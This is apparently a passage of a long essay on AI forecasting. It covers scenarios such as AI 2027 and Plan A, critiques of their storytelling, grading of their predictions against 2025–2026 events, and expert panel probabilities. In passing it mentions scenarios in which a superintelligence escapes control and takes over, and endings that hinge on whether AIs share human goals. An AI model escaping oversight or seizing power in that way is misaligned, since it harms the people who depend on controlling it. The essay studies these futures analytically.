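Ana's and Ben's forecasts remain about ten years apart until AI does most of the research, when the gap shrinks to one year. They therefore agree roughly on what would follow automated research, and disagree mainly about whether automated coding would soon lead to it. Their original medians of 2032 and 2042 couldn't have shown this. The exercise gives no evidence about which of them is right.

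Nearly all of the 23 people who returned feedback forms said the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the main benefit was getting people to do something they had already wanted to do. Organisers of a later version for a student group dropped the stage-by-stage probabilities and thought this was an improvement. They found this step, which connects stories to probabilities, the least worthwhile, perhaps because it is hard to do well in an afternoon. The feedback measures satisfaction, which can mislead. The business students in the demand experiment also rated scenarios as useful, although the scenarios made their forecasts worse.

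### Testing a policy with a story

The AI Futures Project has since used scenarios to examine policies. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo challenge anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company is acting in its own interests. The writer has found a weakness if the plan works only because someone ignores an obvious advantage.

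One of Turner and Kokotajlo's examples comes from their own work. Their team wanted to write a story in which the US and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. But each country could gain a large lead by secretly continuing, and each would know that the other could too. A robust agreement would therefore need a way to detect cheating, and much of the technology for this didn't exist. The team added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and also changed their real policy priorities. A modeller who represented the pause as a fixed cut in computing power could easily have missed the problem, because the model would run without any reason for China to comply.

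The finished scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 after about a year's work. It recommends Plan A, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and put them all in data centres that both sides can inspect.

Writing this plan required calculating how much a country could do with hidden chips. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. We can check this roughly using Kokotajlo's guess in the Lawfare interview that research goes about three times slower with a tenth of the computing power. If the same pattern holds, a year's progress would take about seven years with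 1.5% of the computing power. That is shorter than the team's estimate, but it also suggests that cheating would be slow.

The team spent a year writing Plan A but noticed at least one weakness only after publication. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation in the US would make such a deal more likely, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that he wants the US to regulate first and then invite China to match it. Scenario writers hope that putting events in order will help them find this kind of mistake.

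A plausible story also doesn't show that a policy is good or likely to happen. Turner and Kokotajlo compare such a story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but shouldn't award the contract on alone. The Plan A team gives its plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, criticised its "selective optimism". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports Ngo's complaint that readers can't easily tell which events the team recommends and which it included for realism. The team published a supplement that separates the two, but people who read only the story won't see it.

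A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted the assumption that governments follow their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs and changing export controls. Kokotajlo replied that the assumption is only a check. He said a plan may depend on a president acting irrationally, but its author should explain why the president would.

Governments more often use scenarios to test policies against several futures. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for instance, describes five futures to help policymakers find policies that would work in all of them. Scenario scrutiny tests one plan in one future, which allows more depth, but the plan might fail in every other future. Turner and Kokotajlo consider this perhaps the biggest risk of their method and recommend writing several scenarios.

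### Whether the storytelling does the persuading

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he thinks AI 2027 persuades readers through narrative technique rather than its forecasts. The story explains one advance by having data centres produce training data day and night while the AI gets smarter every day. Marcus objects that companies can generate and check such data for mathematics, but not for questions like how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go. Later, the story introduces a new AI through a briefing to the president, which moves the plot forward without explaining how anyone built the AI.

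Marcus accepts that the timelines supplement makes a decent case that superhuman coders *could* arrive by 2027, but objects that the thriller leaves readers with a much stronger impression than the supplement justifies. The order in which the team worked gives this objection some support, since Kokotajlo says that the events were the team's best guess and that Alexander then made the text more engaging. If so, the rewriting could make readers more confident without giving them new evidence.

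Marcus's own estimate is less convincing. He assumes that the story needs eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, which gives a combined probability of about 4 in 100 billion. He calls 5% generous but doesn't derive it. If each condition instead had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the story would be 100 million times as likely, at 0.4%. Both figures leave out every other route to a takeover. Marcus also expected AI agents that help with research to remain demonstrations for years. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026, mostly because of AI, is strong evidence against that.

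### Whether the form hides choices

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, and Jessica Dai argue that AI 2027 makes its events look inevitable by telling a smooth story and stressing its writers' forecasting credentials. Huang would have preferred a list of what drives AI progress and what people could do to change its direction. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found AI 2027 depressing, and Huang doubts that discouraging such people is useful. When the story reaches a decision, humanity's fate depends on a few votes in one committee, which leaves almost everyone else with nothing to do.

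Kokotajlo replied to Huang that recommendations would come later and would make more sense to people who understood where AI was heading by default. Plan A followed 15 months after AI 2027. Huang thought it might have been better to delay AI 2027 and publish the two together.

Huang and Dai also found it hard to identify the cruxes in AI 2027, although supporters say that concrete stories help with this. They couldn't tell which details the authors would defend or which research supported which claim. Dai expects that if a predicted event didn't happen, the authors would say the general trend still held. The AI Futures Project concedes part of this in its post on scenario scrutiny, acknowledging that a scenario doesn't show how confident its authors are in each part and that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI."

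This doesn't necessarily contradict what writers report. Two people who have each written a dated story can compare them and find where they diverge, as Kokotajlo recommends, but a reader with only one story has nothing to compare it with. Scenarios may therefore help people find disagreements mainly when both sides write them.

Some people value the details more for communication than for accuracy. Sun doubts many of AI 2027's predictions but likes the format because it makes people consider a wider range of futures. Some details seem to be there for readers' benefit. In Plan A, people hand some powers of government to AIs in 2040, and an intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander says the explosion comes so soon only for "narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long. Kokotajlo tells readers not to read much into Vance's victory.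 The lie detector, by contrast, changed what the team thought was possible. Both kinds of detail look alike in the finished text, so the amount of detail in a scenario is a poor guide to how much its authors learned from writing it.

### Many stories as a remedy

When Sun asked whether the format creates an illusion of certainty, Kokotajlo agreed that the probability of the exact story is "extremely small". He called it one path through a tree of possible futures and said the remedy is to write stories about more of the branches. He especially wants stories from people who work at AI companies and from people who expect AI to go well.

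Kokotajlo's team held a contest for alternative scenarios, but only about 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo judged most of the entries to be of very low quality. In one, life stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly escapes and takes over. In another, a speech by the Pope leads the world to adopt global government. The team judged entries mainly on plausibility, so stories that conflicted with its own view of AI may have been at a disadvantage. Still, if 15 attempts produced little that the organisers could use, other forecasters can't count on getting good alternatives.

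An early alternative to AI 2027, by a writer called Yitzi, shows how quickly the number of possible futures grows. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. In reply, Kokotajlo and colleagues supposed that each shock had a 30% chance. If the shocks are independent, there is a 34% chance that none happens and a 3% chance that all three do. AI 2027, which has none of them, and Yitzi's story therefore cover about 37% of the possibilities between them. Neither covers the futures with one or two shocks, which make up the other 63%.

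Three yes-or-no questions give eight branches, and ten give 1,024. No team will write that many stories, so scenario writers have to choose a few and tell readers how likely each group of similar futures is. Without those probabilities, readers may assume that the branches are equally likely, or that the longest one is the forecast. A team that has estimated the probabilities has built a simple probabilistic model, and its stories illustrate some of the outcomes.

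## How published scenarios and models have scored

By late 2026, many of the dates in Kokotajlo's two scenarios had passed, and several people had checked the stories claim by claim. Takeoff models are harder to score, because most of their probabilities are for milestones still ahead.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo wrote the essay “What 2026 Looks Like” in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader picked out 35 predictions the essay made for 2022 to 2024 and graded each one.

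| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Over half the predictions were completely right, and the score is 67% if ambiguous or partly right ones get half credit. The share of wrong predictions rose to almost a third for 2024, as we would expect in a story where each year builds on guesses about the year before.

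A score of 67% is hard to judge. Under the same rules, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov earned about 41% of the available points in an earlier study, but his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is a closer comparison because each edition ends with about ten plain predictions for the next year. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, which is 57% if partial hits get half credit. Kokotajlo did somewhat better while looking up to three years ahead. But these scores also depend on how difficult the claims were and who marked them. The reader who graded Kokotajlo's essay spent about an hour on it, went mostly by intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Lifland.

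*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) goes through Kokotajlo's essay with him. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that by 2023 companies would spend over $100 million on training a model and earn it back within a year or two. He also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer before answering. He wrongly predicted that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024 and that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate systems for each political camp.

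Some predictions came true, but not in the way the forecaster expected. Kokotajlo expected capable AI agents in 2025 and thought developers would get them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Capable agents did appear that year, but developers had trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. A grader who checks only for "capable agents by 2025" would give full credit despite the mistake about training.

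Kokotajlo also thought that AI assistants would play video games with their users. He later realised that processing the images would cost too much for the little revenue the feature would bring, and told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side.

### The pace of AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. Instead of marking each one right or wrong, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if events are moving as fast as in the story and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. In simplified form,

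pace = time the story allowed for a change / time the change really took

For example, the leading AI company in the scenario reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion at publication, reached $500 billion in October, after about six months. Its valuation therefore rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

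If a predicted change is still incomplete, the grader has to estimate how far along it is. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, so progress was about 0.2 times the predicted pace, assuming scores rise in a straight line.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
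|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| How much AI speeds up software research | A noticeable speedup already in early 2025 | Behind pace |

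Combining all the measures, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

Two of the measures are especially uncertain. Companies say little about their training runs, so the team could only guess that none had been much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The research speedup was behind pace mainly because the team had overestimated its starting value. AI 2027 came out before METR reported a trial in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower, although they thought it had made them 20% faster. The AI Futures Project later estimated that the speedup in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025.

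The team used the multiplier to re-estimate when takeoff would happen. In AI 2027, takeoff lasts from the start to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted these dates with the AI Futures Model and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

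This method assumes that a delay in 2025 stretches takeoff by the same proportion. That is doubtful, because the speed of takeoff depends on how much AI accelerates research, and that effect was small in 2025. A scenario could predict the start of takeoff too early and still be right about how long takeoff lasts.

### What goes into the average

The 65% is an average over prediction categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo got a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across the 15 individual predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

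The score can depend on whether one averages over predictions or over categories. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace, and the other eight, in four categories of two, are at half pace. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73%. The average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%. The team preferred to average over categories because it was less sure what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than how much of it companies would have. This seems reasonable, and it also made the forecast look less accurate than averaging over predictions would have.

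In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the type of average. By then it had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which it had done badly. It had also begun to estimate separately how much public models and companies' internal models sped up research. These changes to the set of predictions could therefore explain part of the rise from 65%.

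Small differences in pace noticeably change the dates. Kokotajlo calculated that the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

The multiplier also depends on which forecast is used as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the team had drawn separately.

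Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the claims without numbers that AI 2027 made about 2025 to be on pace, though they admitted that one long passage about how companies train AI described things that were already true. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. The chapter for mid-2026 did worse. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority, but the AI Futures Project found no sign of this. But the story's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the real gap of about seven.

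A commenter on the grading pointed out that nobody can check a claim that an AI shares human goals until something goes wrong. Both endings of AI 2027 depend on such claims, so a good score for the early chapters is little help in judging the endings.

### Outside graders

Johannes Haus, a consultant, runs an independent tracker that divides AI 2027 into 66 testable hypotheses. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a progress check by MIT Technology Review, reports that until about November 2026 Haus put progress at roughly 70% of the story's pace.

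*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an April 2026 post that appears to describe the same tracker at an earlier stage, rates 53 predictions. It lists 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The post reports a score of 51%, counting all 53 predictions. The score would be 61% without those not yet testable, and 87% without the emerging ones as well.

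The tracker's author uses AI agents to gather evidence every week and approves each change of verdict by hand. The author also checks the verdicts against outside references, including the AI 2027 team's grading. If this is Haus's tracker, his 70% is not entirely independent of the team's figures, so the agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Capability claims and social claims

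In April 2026, the tracker's author thought most of AI 2027's predictions about capabilities were behind schedule, while those about safety, security and government were ahead of it. The main example of an early development was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. In the story, an AI gains this ability in early 2027, about a year after one actually did.

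By December, MIT Technology Review had found AI 2027 largely correct about revenue, power use, data centre spending, coding and hacking, but much weaker on the effects on society, according to Newsroom America. The scenario had predicted a 30% rise in the stock market and a protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington, and neither had happened. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, noted that the promised productivity gains had yet to appear.

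The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The tracker's author counted hacking as a risk and MIT Technology Review counted it as a capability, but both found that it had arrived on or ahead of schedule. Capabilities had also advanced quickly between April and December.

The reader who graded the 2021 essay had a similar impression, that specific technical claims were more accurate than claims about society. On this record, Kokotajlo's scenarios did best on quantities such as revenue and spending, which a modeler could also have extrapolated, and worse on people's reactions. This is awkward for people who value stories for showing how governments, companies and the public respond to one another.

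The takeoff models made no predictions about protests or Chinese industrial policy, so the record doesn't show that models would do better on social questions. A story can also usefully raise a possibility even if it gets the date wrong. But AI 2027's account of how governments behave during takeoff probably deserves less trust than its account of how quickly AI learns to code.

### A survey of the same year

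We can also compare AI 2027 with forecasts for 2025 that were made without writing a story. In the AI Digest's AI 2025 survey, participants predicted benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion for the end of 2025. The AI Digest, the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI analysed the answers together in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | AI 2027 | AI 2025 survey |
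|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 (reality: 74.5%) | 88% by the end of 2025 (reality: 81%) |
| Revenue | OpenAI at $18 billion (reality: about $20 billion) | Leading companies' total too low by a factor of about two |
| AI's prominence in public opinion | Too high | Too high |

Both forecasts overestimated scores on the coding benchmark and public attention to AI. The AI Futures Project calls its forecast of public attention its biggest error, but suspects it chose a poor measure. AI 2027 did better on revenue. These few results don't clearly show whether writing a story made the forecasts for 2025 better or worse, and the benchmark forecasts are for different dates.

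Forecasts made in 2025 often underestimated AI progress over the following year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events and considered AI 2027 one of the most accurate. Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI researchers were much further off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

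AI advanced faster than most people expected during this period, so anyone who always chose the fast option would have looked like a good forecaster. AI 2027 was a fast scenario even by its authors' own standards, so its high ranking doesn't show that they could tell which developments would be fast and which slow. Their mixed results on valuation, coding, revenue and public opinion in 2025 are better evidence, and they suggest only moderate skill.

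### Cotra's inputs

Cotra's 2020 forecast, based on the cost of training AI, has one of the longest records among takeoff and timelines models. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Nobody can score those medians yet, but her model's inputs are easier to check.

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast and found that she had been close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. From those two inputs she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. The model's main error was its estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the 30% rate and 243 times as efficient at the 200% rate.

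Alexander explains that Cotra estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from an easy image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do. Smaller errors, such as leaving out the growing length of training runs, also made the forecast too late.

Because the model multiplied its inputs, one bad estimate was enough to make the predicted date wrong, even though others were good. The separate inputs let reviewers find the bad estimate and correct it.

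### Medians that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since AI 2027. It moved them later during 2025, and it attributes much of the three-to-five-year delay in its December 2025 model to one changed assumption, that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. In 2026 it moved its forecasts earlier again, including its medians for AC.

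| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed to the growing usefulness of coding agents as well as the faster growth in time horizons. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a more demanding milestone, to arrive in 2027.

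Critics sometimes treat revisions like these as a sign of bad forecasting, but good forecasters also change their minds. What they should avoid is a change they could have predicted, because they could have made it already. Their present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

P(event) = P(evidence) × P(event given evidence) + P(no evidence) × P(event given no evidence)

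In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Suppose he also expected a 4% chance of finding evidence that would raise this to 95%. If no such evidence appeared, his probability should fall to about 48%. A large jump is consistent with good forecasting if the forecaster considers such jumps unlikely and makes small changes in the opposite direction when they don't happen.

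In April, August and November, the team revised its medians to earlier dates. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this pattern alone doesn't show the team was too slow to update.

Comparing a forecast with a later one is also a risky way to grade it. In 2025, Lifland's timelines model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate and had again moved the model's dates later, but by less. Three months later he expected SAR in 2027, which made the original adjustment look like a mistake, although no milestone had settled in either month whether it was one.

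### The miss of November 2026

The model's clearest failure so far concerns how much AI speeds up AI progress. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, the team's August 2026 forecasts implied less than a 4% chance that the speedup would be 1.7-fold or more in November. Less than three months after those forecasts, METR's report on Anthropic implied that it was about 1.7-fold.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. Events therefore took 19 months from the scenario's publication to reach a point it had placed at about 24 months, which is roughly 126% of the predicted pace. Yet in August the AI Futures Project had found the research speedup well behind its other measures. The change is so large that it probably reflects a different method as well as faster progress. The August grading used estimates of how much AI helped with software research,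 whereas the November figure came mostly from how fast test scores were rising.

On this measure, the story did better than the more careful model that the same team built later. The December 2025 change that slowed the model's forecast also concerned how much AI would help research before full automation, which the model then underestimated. The change seemed reasonable because METR's trial had shown that AI helped developers less than people thought. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the team updated too far.

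Lifland and colleagues' diagnosis is tentative. The first likely cause they list is how the model handles coding as AI approaches the AC milestone. They also infer that each extra point on a capabilities index has recently added more to research speed than earlier points did. If so, a model fitted to the earlier relationship would predict too small a speedup. They repeated the analysis using only the runs that matched METR's figure, which gave new dates but did not identify the fault.

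### How good the evidence is

We can't be sure that the 4% event happened. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Their estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

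The estimate also depends on which models METR includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR adds models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

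METR also had to guess how much of the acceleration came from AI. Applying its guess of 80% to a total speedup of 1.4-fold leaves only about 1.3-fold due to AI, which would not clearly contradict the August forecast. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted material, telling METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Some of the remaining evidence comes from employees' own estimates. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

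We can still ask how bad the forecast looks when the outcome is uncertain. Treat the forecast as exactly 4%, and let *q* be the chance that the speedup really was at least 1.7-fold. The expected Brier score is

*q* × (0.04 − 1)² + (1 − *q*) × 0.04²

If *q* is 50%, which is reasonable for someone who accepts METR's central figures, the score is about 0.46, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. If *q* is 20%, the score is about 0.19, which is better than 0.25, and the two are equal when *q* is about 27%. A reader who thinks METR's estimate is probably much too high therefore has no reason to count this as a failure, but most readers who take the report seriously should count it as one.

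### How much one miss can show

Even a clear miss at 4% is weak evidence of bad calibration if the team made many forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes 25 independent forecasts, each with a 4% chance of turning out wrong, will get at least one wrong about 64% of the time:

1 − 0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.64

However, the team's forecasts are not independent. Its dates for AC, SAR and later milestones all come from the same inputs and equations, so they would tend to be wrong together. The forecasts therefore provide far fewer than 25 separate tests. The miss also matters more than an error about a company's valuation, because it concerned the feedback loop that drives takeoff.

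Scoring more small forecasts would help in judging calibration, but 15 would not be enough. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 15 independent claims, the standard error of the share that comes true is √(0.7 × 0.3/15), or about 12 percentage points. Anything from about 47% to 93% would therefore be unsurprising. The range is wider if many of the claims depend on how fast AI improves overall.

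The pace multiplier doesn't measure calibration. Two forecasters who publish the same story will always get the same multiplier, even if one privately thinks it has a 60% chance of happening on time and the other thinks 5%.

### Which forecasts get graded

The same group published AI 2027, a story of fast AI progress, and the AI Futures Model, which has later, slower medians. One of the two will therefore look impressive whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Kokotajlo and colleagues openly said that their medians were later than 2027, but readers can't fairly credit the group for the better forecast without also counting the other one.

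People also tend to grade the forecasts they remember. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay predicting artificial general intelligence by 2027, has been graded at least three times. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four still open or too early to grade. The *State of AI Report* notes that nobody checks most forecasts for the year ahead.

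This matters most for the 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Suppose 100 people had written scenarios that year, and each scenario had a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck. About five would have looked impressive, and those would have attracted the graders. By 2025, the essay was well known partly because it had turned out well. Astral Codex Ten said that a reader who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

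AI 2027 is less likely to have been singled out because of a lucky success, since it became famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be. Kokotajlo was also its lead author, so its accuracy partly tests whether his earlier success came from skill. The results so far suggest that he is better than most at predicting the general direction and speed of AI progress, though they don't show whether this comes from writing scenarios or from years of following the field.

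Later chapters may be harder to grade. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review raised the concern that most of the story's pivotal moments happen out of public view. If AI companies come to value their best models more as internal tools than as products, they may stop releasing them, and outsiders would have to rely even more on reports like METR's.

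## Expert panels that put probabilities on scenarios

A reader who gets several scenarios without probabilities has to guess how likely each one is. Researchers can instead ask a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. Climate researchers argued about whether to do this long before anyone tried it with AI.

### The climate scenarios of 2000

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It based them on storylines about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC wrote that there was "no single most likely, 'central,' or 'best-guess' scenario" and gave none of them a probability.

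The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected the next year in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Nature, 2001). The IPCC had projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, and a government would prepare very differently for a 30% chance of 5.8°C than for a 1% chance. Schneider argued that if experts refused to give probabilities, people who knew less would supply their own.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in Nature two months later. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments, and that nobody can rerun the 21st century. Each future also results from a long series of "what if" assumptions, which they thought nobody could follow through to an overall probability. They concluded that experts' numbers would give a false impression of knowledge and that readers would stop taking the uncertainty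 seriously.

Users soon supplied their own odds. In July 2001, Wigley and Raper (2001) needed probabilities for emissions to estimate the range of future warming. The IPCC had given none, so they assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely and got a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. But equal weights make the chance of an outcome depend on how many scenarios of that kind the modelling teams chose to write. If 14 of 35 scenarios have high emissions, equal weights give high emissions a 40% chance. If the teams had written only seven of those 14, the chance would be 25%. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake when they imagined many ways for Canada to break up.

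Other researchers put probabilities on the physics and treated emissions as given. The IPCC (2007) cites a study that ran many versions of a climate model for a future in which carbon dioxide levels off near 450 parts per million. In 5% of those versions, local warming passed the assumed threshold for losing the West Antarctic ice sheet. This figure applies only to that future, but readers can use it without knowing how likely that future is.

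In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in Nature that studies kept presenting RCP8.5, a later scenario with very high emissions, as "business as usual", though it had become increasingly implausible. In 2021 the IPCC itself described the likelihood of such high emissions as low. Schneider was therefore right about what users would do, but that doesn't show that experts in 2000 would have chosen good probabilities, which Grübler and Nakicenovic doubted.

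### Slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has tried the combination for AI. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 339 experts.

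In mid-2025 the panel read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" future, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult research problems. In the "rapid" future, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. A "moderate" future lies between them. On average, the experts assigned 28% to the slow future and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

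These descriptions each cover a single date rather than a sequence of events, so the panel's probability for each future includes every route to it, whereas AI 2027 describes one route. But the descriptions can't be used to tell how fast takeoff would be, because AI could reach the rapid future through five years of steady progress or a sudden jump in 2030.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what else would happen in the slow and rapid futures. The table gives the experts' median answers from two surveys between May and July, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

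| Outcome | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

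Readers can check these answers against one another by adding up the risk over the three futures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 when the question didn't specify a future. If we use 28%, 49% and 23% as the weights, the moderate future needs a risk of about 1.2% to produce that total:

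0.28 × 1% + 0.49 × 1.2% + 0.23 × 5% ≈ 2%

That is believable, though it puts the moderate future much closer to the slow one than to the rapid one. The check is rough because it combines medians and averages from surveys almost a year apart.

Faster AI progress may not account for the fivefold difference in risk, because an expert who imagines a rapid future may also imagine weak regulation or a race with China.

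The panel can forecast political events that takeoff models leave out. In the May–June survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Panels need strict rules like this to score forecasts, but a planner who cared about government intervention would still have learned a lot from the suspension.

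### Medians that hide a disagreement

LEAP's dates are much later than those of the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier.

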